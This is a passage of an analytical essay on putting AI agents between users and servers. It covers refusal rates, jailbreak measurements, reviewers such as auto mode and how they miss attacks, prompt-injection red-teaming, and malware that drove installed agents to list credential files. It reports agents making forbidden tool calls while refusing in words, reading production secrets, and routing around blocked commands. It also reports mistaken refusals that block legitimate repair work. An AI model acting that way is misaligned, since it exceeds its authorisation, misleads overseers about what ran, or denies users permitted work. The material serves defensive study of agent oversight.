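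Suppose a question takes two minutes of the key holder's time, and the model has a 10% chance of being wrong about which logs she means. If the model only moves the logs to another disk, she would need ten minutes to move them back after a mistake. The expected loss from going ahead is 10% × 10 = 1 minute, which is less than the two minutes a question takes, so the model should go ahead. Asking would make sense only if the model were more than 20% likely to be wrong.

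Now suppose it deletes the logs, no backup exists, and replacing what the auditors need would take 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. With a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 10% × 6,000 = 600 minutes, far more than the 2 minutes it takes to ask. The model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 2 / 6,000, or one in 3,000. No model can judge its own reading that precisely, so in practice it should ask before running any irreversible command that could cause a large loss.

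The model can often reduce the risk without asking the user. It can lower p by looking something up, such as who owns a job, or lower L by choosing a less destructive command. For example, compressing the old logs would free much of the space without losing any data.

Current agents don't follow the rule very well. The possible loss should strongly affect whether they ask, but in Ji and colleagues' tests they asked mainly when the target was unclear and took little account of the damage. When a request leaves out a limit, the model may not suspect that anything is wrong and so may estimate p as close to zero. Huang and colleagues estimated that if users had answered every question the agents asked, the share of fully successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. When the limits were missing, the share of runs that stayed within them would have risen only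 from 4.7% to 9.4%.

Developers can change how often an agent asks clarifying questions through its harness or its training. Ji and colleagues found that the same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but 10.5% in the OpenCode harness. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a distinct action. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, discourages clarifying questions. *CLEAT (2026)* describes a method for teaching agents when to ask. In one test, agents taught this way asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and they decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of vague and complete instructions combined.

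People may stop reading questions if they are asked too many. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. If the key holder answers carefully with probability q, a question is worth asking when qpL > c, and each unnecessary question may lower q for the next one.

Suppose she catches 90% of misreadings when questions are rare but only 20% when they arrive all day. A question about the irreversible deletion is then worth 20% × 600 = 120 minutes instead of 540. It is still well worth asking, but the other questions have reduced its value by 420 minutes. A question about moving logs to another disk can save her one minute at most. So the objection is a good reason to stop asking about harmless steps, but not about irreversible ones.

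The form of the question matters too. The user can approve a permission prompt without reading it, but she has to read "Which of these four directories do you mean?" to answer it. Even that question wouldn't bring up the audit, though "Does anyone still need last year's logs?" probably would.

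## Whether a model stops a malicious user or a thief with stolen access

A model can lose data by misreading an honest key holder's request, but it may also stop a malicious one. Suppose a thief takes over a support worker's account, or the worker turns hostile. If the company had given its support staff SSH logins, the attacker could run anything the account permits. If the staff can reach the server only through a model in Slack, the attacker has to ask the model, which may refuse.

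### Identity, permission and refusal

Authentication establishes who is asking, authorisation establishes what that person may do, and refusal is the model's own judgement that a request looks harmful.

| Check | What it goes by | When it stops a thief using the worker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | A password, key or other proof | Never, if he has stolen the proof |
| Authorisation | The permissions of the account | When he asks for something the worker may not do |
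| Refusal | The request and the rest of the context | When the request looks harmful to the model |

The first two checks apply to the thief exactly as they apply to the worker, so only refusal might stop him from doing something the worker is allowed to do.

Putting a model between users and a shell can also weaken authorisation. Commands normally run under the account that started the harness, so a company that connects 20 support workers to one agent through Slack may give that account every permission that any of the 20 needs. A thief with one worker's Slack password can then ask the agent to run commands that the worker's own login would not have allowed. The kernel checks only the agent's account, so unless the harness checks the worker's role, only a refusal by the model would stop the thief.

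### How much refusal could help

A thief with stolen shell access can run commands directly. If he has to go through a language model, the model must issue the commands for him, and models refuse some harmful requests. Some attacks that would succeed through a shell will therefore fail through the model, provided the thief has no other way in and the permissions are the same in both arrangements.

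The model stops a share v × r × g of all attackers, where v is the share of attackers whose request looks harmful, r is the share of those whom the model refuses, and g is the share of refused attackers who can't get the same result with different wording. AI companies publish good measurements of r, but v and g matter just as much.

Many damaging commands look routine, which keeps v low. Copying the customer database can be a backup or a theft. Adding a login key can give a new colleague access or let an intruder come back later. Deleting old logs can free disk space or destroy evidence. If the thief's request and its context match the worker's, the model will refuse both people equally often. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to the support staff.

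The model could ask why the user needs the copy, but the thief can lie. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. In July, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as cooperating with misuse less than any other model it tested. The harness could attach a verified name and role to each message. This would expose a support worker posing as a manager, but not a thief, whose messages would carry the worker's name and role.

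Anthropic decides who gets its least restricted systems, rather than leaving that to the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but only Fable, which has stronger safeguards, is open to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for security work apply through a Cyber Verification Program. A user can't get the same access by telling Fable that he works in security.

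### How often coding agents refuse

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) has the newest published refusal rates for a coding agent. Anthropic gave Claude, working in Claude Code, 61 cyber requests that break the company's usage policy, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive requests that the policy permits, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran each request 10 times. In a second test, Claude controlled a computer and received 112 harmful tasks, including collecting people's data without permission. Both tests ran without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

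| Model | Refused harmful coding requests | Refused harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

The differences between the four newer models are small. The 4.2-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 amounts to two or three of the 61 requests.

A model can raise its refusal rate by refusing more of everything, so how often it helps with permitted requests matters too. Haiku 5.5 refused malicious requests more often than Haiku 4.5 and also helped with more of the permitted ones (98.9%, up from 88.7%). By contrast, Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

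Even a low rate of mistaken refusals matters when administrators can reach the shell only through the model. An administrator responding to a break-in has to read login records, stop unfamiliar programs and lock accounts, all of which can look like an attack. If she makes 30 such requests and the model has an independent 1.1% chance of failing to help with each, there is a 28% chance that it refuses at least one. With SSH access she could run the refused command herself, but a thief who stole her key could also run commands without going through the model.

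As with prompt injection, an average refusal rate, such as the 84.3% for Haiku 5.5, doesn't show how much repetition helps an attacker. If every request had the same chance of refusal, an attacker who sent one request 10 times would get it through at least once about 82% of the time. If the model always refused some requests and always accepted the others, repetition wouldn't help, but about one request in six would work the first time.

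Products can add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or replies for dangerous content. When Fable 5's classifiers trigger, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic tuned these classifiers conservatively, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced mistaken blocks but kept a wide safety margin, so the classifiers still stop some harmless security work.

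### Rewording a refused request

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) measured how often automated jailbreaks worked on three of Anthropic's models. A separate language model without safety training reworded 7,826 harmful requests of all kinds. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer genuinely harmful.

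Franco ran two types of attack in full against all three models. In one, the attacking model adapted its wording to the replies, and in the other it reworded the request once without feedback. The results for cyber requests were:

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the replies | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Reworded once | 7.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Both together | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

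The highest rate on cyber requests was 18.5%, for a second adaptive attack against Opus 4.8.

These rates aren't comparable with the share of plain requests that got through in Anthropic's test, though most are lower, because the requests differed and Franco counted an answer only if the judges found real harm in it. The judges also saw only answers that an automated scorer had already flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Franco did not model the full safeguards of a finished product, which might lower them. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1.

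A newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak. Across all types of harm, the two attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.19% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. Fable 5 also returned no answer to 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and an empty answer can't count as a success.

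Locking an account after several refusals, to stop a user from rewording refused requests, would have missed many of the successful attacks in Franco's test. When the adaptive attack worked on either Fable model, it did so at the first step about half the time.

Franco measured written answers, which is the main limitation when applying the results to a gatekeeper. The thief in the example wants the model to run a command, and what a model writes doesn't reliably predict what it does with its tools.

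### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in writing also refrain from carrying it out. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in six fields, including managing computer infrastructure. They then asked the models to take forbidden actions, wording most of the requests to get around the models' safety training. Ordinary software recorded whether each model attempted a forbidden tool call and whether its final reply contained a refusal.

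In some runs, the model made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its reply. The researchers found 219 such cases, about 5% of the runs, even when the standing instructions told the model to verify before any tool call that the action was authorised. All six models did this at least once. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

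How much harm the model does before refusing depends on the tool. The written refusal comes after the tool calls, so in some of these runs the model may have looked up the data and then decided not to hand it over. The researchers counted a case only if the reply contained none of the personal data they had planted. A late refusal still keeps a customer's records from the thief, but it can't restore a deleted directory.

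Infrastructure was one of the two fields where models did worst. With neutral instructions, they avoided forbidden calls in only 21% of infrastructure runs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided them in 49% of infrastructure runs and 98% of human resources runs. Wording also had a large effect. Across all fields, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs when the instructions encouraged tool use and in 73% when they urged caution. Someone writing a gatekeeper's standing instructions can therefore make it less safe without intending to, just by urging it to be thorough.

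The test dates from February 2026, and newer models probably do better. Anthropic had noticed a related problem in its own testing by then. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes the company as saying that some kinds of misuse it found when the model operated a graphical interface were "absent or much rarer" in text-only use. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective when the model used a graphical interface.

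In one of the infrastructure runs, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and reasoned that it should not help bypass security. It still tried to read four production secrets, including a database password, and decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The controls blocked the calls. If a company leaves out such controls because it expects the model to refuse, and the model relies on them as Claude did here, nothing stops a thief from reading the secrets.

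Cartagena and Teixeira also found that blocking forbidden calls didn't detectably reduce how often the models attempted them, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. With neutral instructions, blocking did reduce how often personal data appeared in the replies, by between 6 and 31 points depending on the model. A company checking whether its gatekeeper works needs the record of tool calls, because the chat history can show a refusal even when the command ran.

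### An intruder who finds an agent already installed

An intruder can also reach the machine first and then use the agent there. The s1ngularity malware did this in August 2025. Attackers spread it through altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. The malware prompted any AI command-line tool it found to list files likely to hold passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets.

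Many machines had no such tool, and some agents refused or failed, but others produced the list of files. The malware also collected credentials with ordinary code, so the theft didn't depend on them. The total losses therefore don't show how much the agents contributed.

The malware already ran with the developer's permissions, so the agent didn't give it access to any new files. The agent saved the attackers some of the effort of writing a search that would work on every machine. An installed agent adds more risk when it has logins that the malware could not otherwise use, such as an open connection to a company's cloud account. The model can help here by refusing, but the request comes from the user's own account and may look like an ordinary file search.

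### When the friction is worth having

Refusal works best against someone who says openly what he wants, such as an angry employee acting on impulse or a thief with little skill. If the harness also reports each refusal to a person, a model that refuses 84% of plainly harmful requests has an 84% chance of raising an alarm at an attacker's first such request, even if his second succeeds. If the support staff make 200 sensitive but legitimate requests a month and the model refuses 1.1% of them, the company would have to look into about two false alarms a month, which is manageable. A thief would raise no alarm if his requests looked routine or if he could bypass the model with a stolen SSH key.

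Illustrative figures show why refusal can't replace access control. In the earlier estimate for the example server, stolen credentials contributed 2% × 100 = 2.0 to the yearly risk. Suppose a gatekeeper with the same permissions replaces the shell, half of all thieves make a request that looks harmful (v = 0.5), the model refuses 85% of those (r = 0.85), and half of the refused thieves fail to find a wording that works (g = 0.5). The model then stops 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.5, or about 21%, of the thieves, which lowers the contribution to about 1.6.

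Suppose the company instead limits the account to the few jobs that support staff do, such as restarting a service or looking up one customer's order. A successful thief might then do a tenth of the damage, however he words his requests, and the contribution falls to 2% × 10 = 0.20. The company can set these limits with restricted logins or a list of fixed operations, with or without a model. Putting the gatekeeper in front of the restricted account would reduce the contribution further, to about 0.16, before counting the model's new risks.

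## A model that reviews commands before they run

The company could also use a model only to review commands, letting it block them but not write them. One could argue that, with this limit, a reviewer can only make the server safer.

### The veto argument

Let P be the set of commands that people and agents would run on the example server without a reviewer, and B the set that the reviewer would block. With the reviewer in place, the commands that run are those in P but not in B:

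P \ B ⊆ P

Every harmful command that runs with the reviewer would also have run without it. The same is not true of an operator, because it can write commands that nobody else would have typed.

The inclusion is correct, but the conclusion about risk needs more assumptions:

- Users and agents propose the same commands as before. In practice, a user who trusts the reviewer may take less care, and an agent often tries something else after a block.
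- The reviewer doesn't replace another check.
- Stopping a command never does harm. Blocking a backup or a repair can.
- Reviewing has no side effects. But somebody has to run the reviewing model, and commands can contain passwords.

Whether a reviewer adds a check or replaces one depends on how the user ran the agent before. Claude Code's auto mode adds a check for someone who was running the agent without permission prompts. For someone who was answering those prompts, it replaces her judgement with the model's, so a command she would have refused may now run. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the equivalent feature in Codex, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

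### Checking what a person types

The veto argument fits best when a person still types exact commands and the model only reviews them, as in aegish, a prototype Linux shell. Ordinary software first blocks commands that match known destructive patterns. A language model then decides whether to allow each remaining command, warn the user or block it. After a warning, the user can confirm the command and run it anyway. In its production setting, aegish also uses the kernel to stop approved programs from opening a second, unreviewed shell.

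Its developers tested nine models on 676 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse standard Linux programs, and on 496 harmless commands. Four models blocked more than 95% of the harmful commands, and Gemini 3 Flash blocked the most, at 97.8%. Larger models did not do better. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 92.0% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 blocked 95.7%, partly because safety filters stopped Opus from answering in 21 cases and the test counted each empty answer as a miss.

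All nine models accepted at least 96.8% of the harmless commands, but that figure makes the shell look better than it is, because the test counted a warning on a harmless command as correct. A shell that warned before every harmless command would have scored 100%, and its users would have learned to confirm without reading. The review also adds a delay, which the developers estimate at 10 to 15 seconds per command for most models. At that rate, an administrator who runs 200 commands a day would spend at least half an hour waiting.

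The harmful commands were also ones that an expert could recognize as dangerous from their text. The models did worst on commands that use an ordinary program to run other code indirectly, catching 57% of them on average. A mistake like GitLab's is even harder to catch because the same command would have been correct on the standby server. The benchmark didn't include attackers who adapted to the reviewer, and the developers' own security testing found ways around the reviewer that the benchmark had missed.

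When a person types the commands, adding a reviewer also means sharing data with a new recipient. aegish sends the model each command and, when the command runs a script, the script's contents. An administrator who types a database password in a command therefore gives it to the company that hosts the model. This matters less for agents, whose users already send the whole context to a model provider. Hosting a model in-house would avoid the problem, and the developers list that as future work.

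aegish isn't quite a pure veto either. When one command contains another, aegish reviews the inner command, runs it in a sandbox and shows the model the result, so part of the line can run before the model has judged the whole. And if the connection to the model fails, aegish either blocks every command or warns about every command. An administrator who has logged in to repair the server's outgoing connection would find the stricter setting in her way.

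### How auto mode checks an agent

Claude Code's auto mode reviews what an agent does, and far more people use it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans. Anthropic described the design in March 2026:

1. A program on Anthropic's servers screens the files, web pages and command output that the agent has requested. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the program adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text.
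2. When the agent makes a tool call, the harness applies the user's written rules. It ignores allow rules broad enough to let almost any command through, such as one that permits every Python program.
3. The harness lets read-only tools run without review, and also edits to files inside the project directory.
4. Most other calls, including shell commands, go to a fast filter. This is a model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
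5. If the filter objects, the same model looks again and reasons about the call before deciding.
6. If the model still objects, the harness returns the reason to the agent and tells it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the run.

In both checks the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve a command. It also leaves out tool results, because planted instructions would arrive in them. If a web page gets the agent to send the server's keys to a stranger, the reviewer sees an upload that the user didn't ask for, without the text of the page that prompted it.

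This protection also hides information the reviewer sometimes needs. When an agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whose job it is, because the owner's name appeared only in the output of an earlier command. Anthropic accepts this limitation because it found that adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. This may be because a longer record gives the agent's framing more influence.

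OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, by contrast, reads tool outputs and can run read-only checks, so it could look up the job's owner, but it can also read planted text. It reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox or to use tools that need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

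### How much the reviewers miss

A reviewer can fail by letting a dangerous command through (a false negative) or by blocking a harmless one (a false positive). In March, Anthropic measured both for auto mode:

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
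| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts the blocks on harmless calls from about 850 to 40, but it also lets through some dangerous calls that the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but too readily took something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

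The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. The sample included only cases that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. It therefore excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a reviewer to catch.

Even a false positive rate of 0.4% means that most blocks are mistaken if dangerous commands are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 harmless calls and 10 dangerous ones. Auto mode would block about 40 of the harmless calls and eight of the dangerous ones, so five in six blocks would be mistaken. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a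 block even if every session consisted of 26 harmless calls.

Outside researchers found much higher miss rates when requests were vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the team behind *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because it doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the agents' changes. When the usual command for deleting old build files was unavailable, agents often edited the records directly to the same effect. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check.

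In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in the autumn with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then added one sentence to each request to state which objects the agent was allowed to change, and had the reviewers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions missed, original request | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Missed, limits stated | Blocked, limits stated |
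|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, the reviewers could not reliably tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorised actions slightly more often than unauthorised ones. This is because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A reviewer can't know, for example, that auditors need last year's logs unless someone has mentioned it.

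A stronger reviewing model didn't solve this. When Yang and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the model refused to give a reasoned second judgement on all 197 calls that needed one, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, blocks rose from 23 to 134. The aegish benchmark encountered the same behaviour but counted a missing answer as a miss, so the same refusal can count as a missed threat in one test and a block in another.

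Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. In 384 complete reruns with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an unauthorised action, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. But the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete. A key holder who forgets the auditors when making a request will probably leave them out of the stated limits too.

The experiment also measured the effect of withholding tool results from the reviewer, as auto mode does. Nine models followed the same procedure to review job cancellations where the limits were stated. Reviewers that saw only the commands missed 60% of the unauthorised cancellations, compared with 4% for reviewers that also saw the earlier output.

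Even a reviewer with all this information reads a description of a command, not the code it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a routine request called a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. As with the two software projects that had identical setup notes, a reviewer that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and CARE, a filter based mainly on written rules, did slightly worse. The agent was a small Chinese model and the reviewer was an OpenAI model running inside Claude Code, so the figure reflects auto mode's design more than the performance of Anthropic's own reviewer.

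The researchers' alternative, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the workspace with the network off, records what changed, and shows the reviewer a summary. When it replaced auto mode's reviewer, with the same two models, it reduced the share of harmed tasks to 6.9% and blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins. Unlike a reviewer that can only veto commands, Caper runs each command before anyone approves it and relies on isolation to keep the damage from lasting. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile program could detect the test run and wait to act.

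### People and auto mode on the same commands

The main alternative to auto mode is a person answering many permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. By June, half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

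A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If only three commands in 100 should be refused, a perfectly careful user also approves 97%, and the Codex reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot approved 99%. Other evidence does point to approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without real attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a real decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions vendors not to treat repeated approval as a preference for automation, because it may reflect tiredness or deadline pressure. Users may also shift their attention away from individual approvals. Experienced Claude Code users approve more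 automatically but interrupt the agent more often, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

Anthropic tested attention directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands. The published totals give the full table:

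| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89.0%. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have caught 943 (89.6%), which is 800 more than the testers caught alone and six more than auto mode caught alone.

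The person adds even less protection than the 13.6% catch rate suggests. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, probably because commands that a model classifies as routine tend to look routine to people too. When two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, multiplying their miss rates underestimates how many commands get past both.

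The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue explains some of their misses but not most of them.

Auto mode's lead over the testers is large enough to be hard to dismiss for this kind of user, even though Anthropic paid for the study and published it to support a change to its own product. Someone who caught five times as many as the testers did would have caught 68%, still fewer than auto mode. But the announcement doesn't include the rate of mistaken blocks for the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

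The testers also had little reason to care. They weren't working on their own systems and had nothing to lose, whereas the key holder knows which directory contains the customer database and will have to restore the database if it's lost. If she caught half of the commands that auto mode allows, the two together would stop 94.5%. She is most likely to catch them if there are few prompts.

The study also compares two ways of checking an agent, so it can't show whether an agent with auto mode is safer than direct access. At a shell, the administrator writes the command herself, and how often people overlook a dangerous command in a prompt is weak evidence of how often they would type one. Under direct access, the closest equivalent to reviewing a command in a prompt is pasting one that somebody else wrote, as ClickFix victims do. The testers' result suggests that few people would notice a dangerous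 pasted command, and that a reviewer at the shell could help.

### Real sessions and hired attackers

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

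Users chose their own mode, and that may account for part of the difference. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks every call by hand when a session involves production systems. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm. Anthropic says the difference held at every level of severity, which is some evidence against this explanation, but only assigning modes at random could rule it out.

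Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, attacked auto mode by inserting synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The use of withheld attacks makes this result more convincing than a test on examples Anthropic had already seen, but the work lasted two weeks, and Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes it as a pilot.

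Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test how Claude Code and Codex, as they were in July, handled planted instructions in 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

| Models | Without a reviewer | With the automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% of attacks succeeded | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude's attack success rate of zero is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer. Without the reviewer, about two of 2,160 attempts across three models succeeded (0.09%), so it had almost nothing to stop. The Codex results are better evidence of the effect of reviewing. About 137 of 720 attacks succeeded with full access and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. Some of that reduction comes from the sandbox, which full access switches off. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer about a week before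 Anthropic published, which could change the result.

The test ran the same 72 scenarios ten times each, so its 720 runs aren't independent. If each scenario counts once, zero successful attacks are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind. Outside the test, an attack by the AI Now Institute in 2026 got code to run despite the automated reviewers of both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*.

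### Misplaced trust and blocked repairs

The tester study gives a rough measure of how much extra carelessness a good reviewer can make up for. The testers let 910 dangerous commands through and auto mode let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt 7.8 times as many dangerous commands before more of them ran than the testers allowed. People do hand over more work in auto mode, but nothing suggests an increase that large. Anthropic reports that business users who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes.

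The margin disappears for a careful user. Suppose she reads every prompt and misses 5% of dangerous commands. If she switches to a model reviewer that misses 17%, more than three times as many get through, even if her agent's behavior doesn't change. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for such a user.

Under direct access, the margin depends on the kind of harm. In the illustrative estimate for the example server, key holders' own mistakes contribute 4.0 to the yearly risk, and being tricked into running a command contributes 1.0. Suppose a reviewer at the shell blocked 90% of the commands that attackers trick key holders into running and 20% of key holders' mistakes. The 20% is about the share of unauthorised actions that auto mode caught on vague requests. The two contributions would fall to 0.1 and 3.2, and the total would fall from 7.6 to 5.9. If the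 key holders became less careful and made 25% more mistakes, the contribution from mistakes would return to 4.0 × 1.25 × 0.8 = 4.0, and the reviewer would reduce only the risk from tricks.

Carelessness changes which commands people propose, but a reviewer can do harm even when the proposals stay the same, by blocking a command that would have helped. Willison (2026) relates that in a few runs of Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, auto mode let a malicious program through and then blocked the agent's command to stop it. The reviewer reduced the number of commands that ran but left the server worse off.

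The design of auto mode probably explains this. The agent had found the evidence of the attack in tool results, which the reviewer doesn't see. The reviewer saw only the user's messages and the tool calls, which showed the agent about to kill a program that nobody had mentioned. Auto mode also treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it, and an agent or administrator usually chooses an emergency repair on the spot.

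Repairs also look dangerous because they involve stopping programs, deleting keys and shutting off services, so their false positive rate is probably higher than the 0.4% for everyday calls. Even at 0.4%, an agent that needs 20 commands to contain a break-in has an 8% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. At 10%, the lowest rate among the three products that Yang and colleagues tested with vague requests, the chance is 88%.

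The harm from a mistaken block depends on how quickly a person can overrule it. A Claude Code user can leave auto mode or run the command herself. In Codex, she can approve one retry of the exact action, but OpenAI notes that the reviewer checks the retry too and can still block it. If an agent is running unattended, nobody is there to overrule the block. A person whose only login leads to a reviewed shell like aegish can't overrule a block either, so the company would need to keep at least one login without a reviewer for emergencies.

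## Limits enforced outside the model

If a dangerous command gets past a reviewer, the damage it does depends on what the account, the network rules and the sandbox allow. These limits apply whether a model wrote the command or a person typed it.

### Assuming the model is hostile

One way to find out where a system's protection comes from is to assume the model does whatever an attacker wants and work out what can still happen. This assumption covers planted instructions, false information, jailbreaks and bad guesses.

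If the model goes wrong p times a year on average and can do at most W harm each time, its expected harm per year is at most p × W. Better training, refusals and reviewers such as auto mode lower p, while limits enforced outside the model lower W. An attacker can raise p by rehearsing and repeating an attack, but rewording the attack doesn't change W.

The table applies this test to three ways of letting an agent investigate the full disk on the example server.

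| Arrangement | What a hostile model could still do |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted shell under the key holder's account | Read, change or delete anything her account can; send data anywhere; use saved logins to reach other machines |
| Shell in a sandbox that allows writing to one project directory and contact with a few approved domains | Ruin the project; send out any file it can read through an approved domain; leave behind files that do harm when a program outside the sandbox uses them |
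| Fixed read-only operations on the log directories | Pass on what the logs contain; give the key holder a false report |

The false report matters because the key holder may act on it. If a hostile model can't delete the database, its false report might lead her to delete it.

The test also has to cover all of an agent's tools together. A tool that only reads logs and a tool that only contacts websites may each be fairly harmless, but an agent with both can send the logs to a stranger.

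### Accounts, network rules and sandboxes

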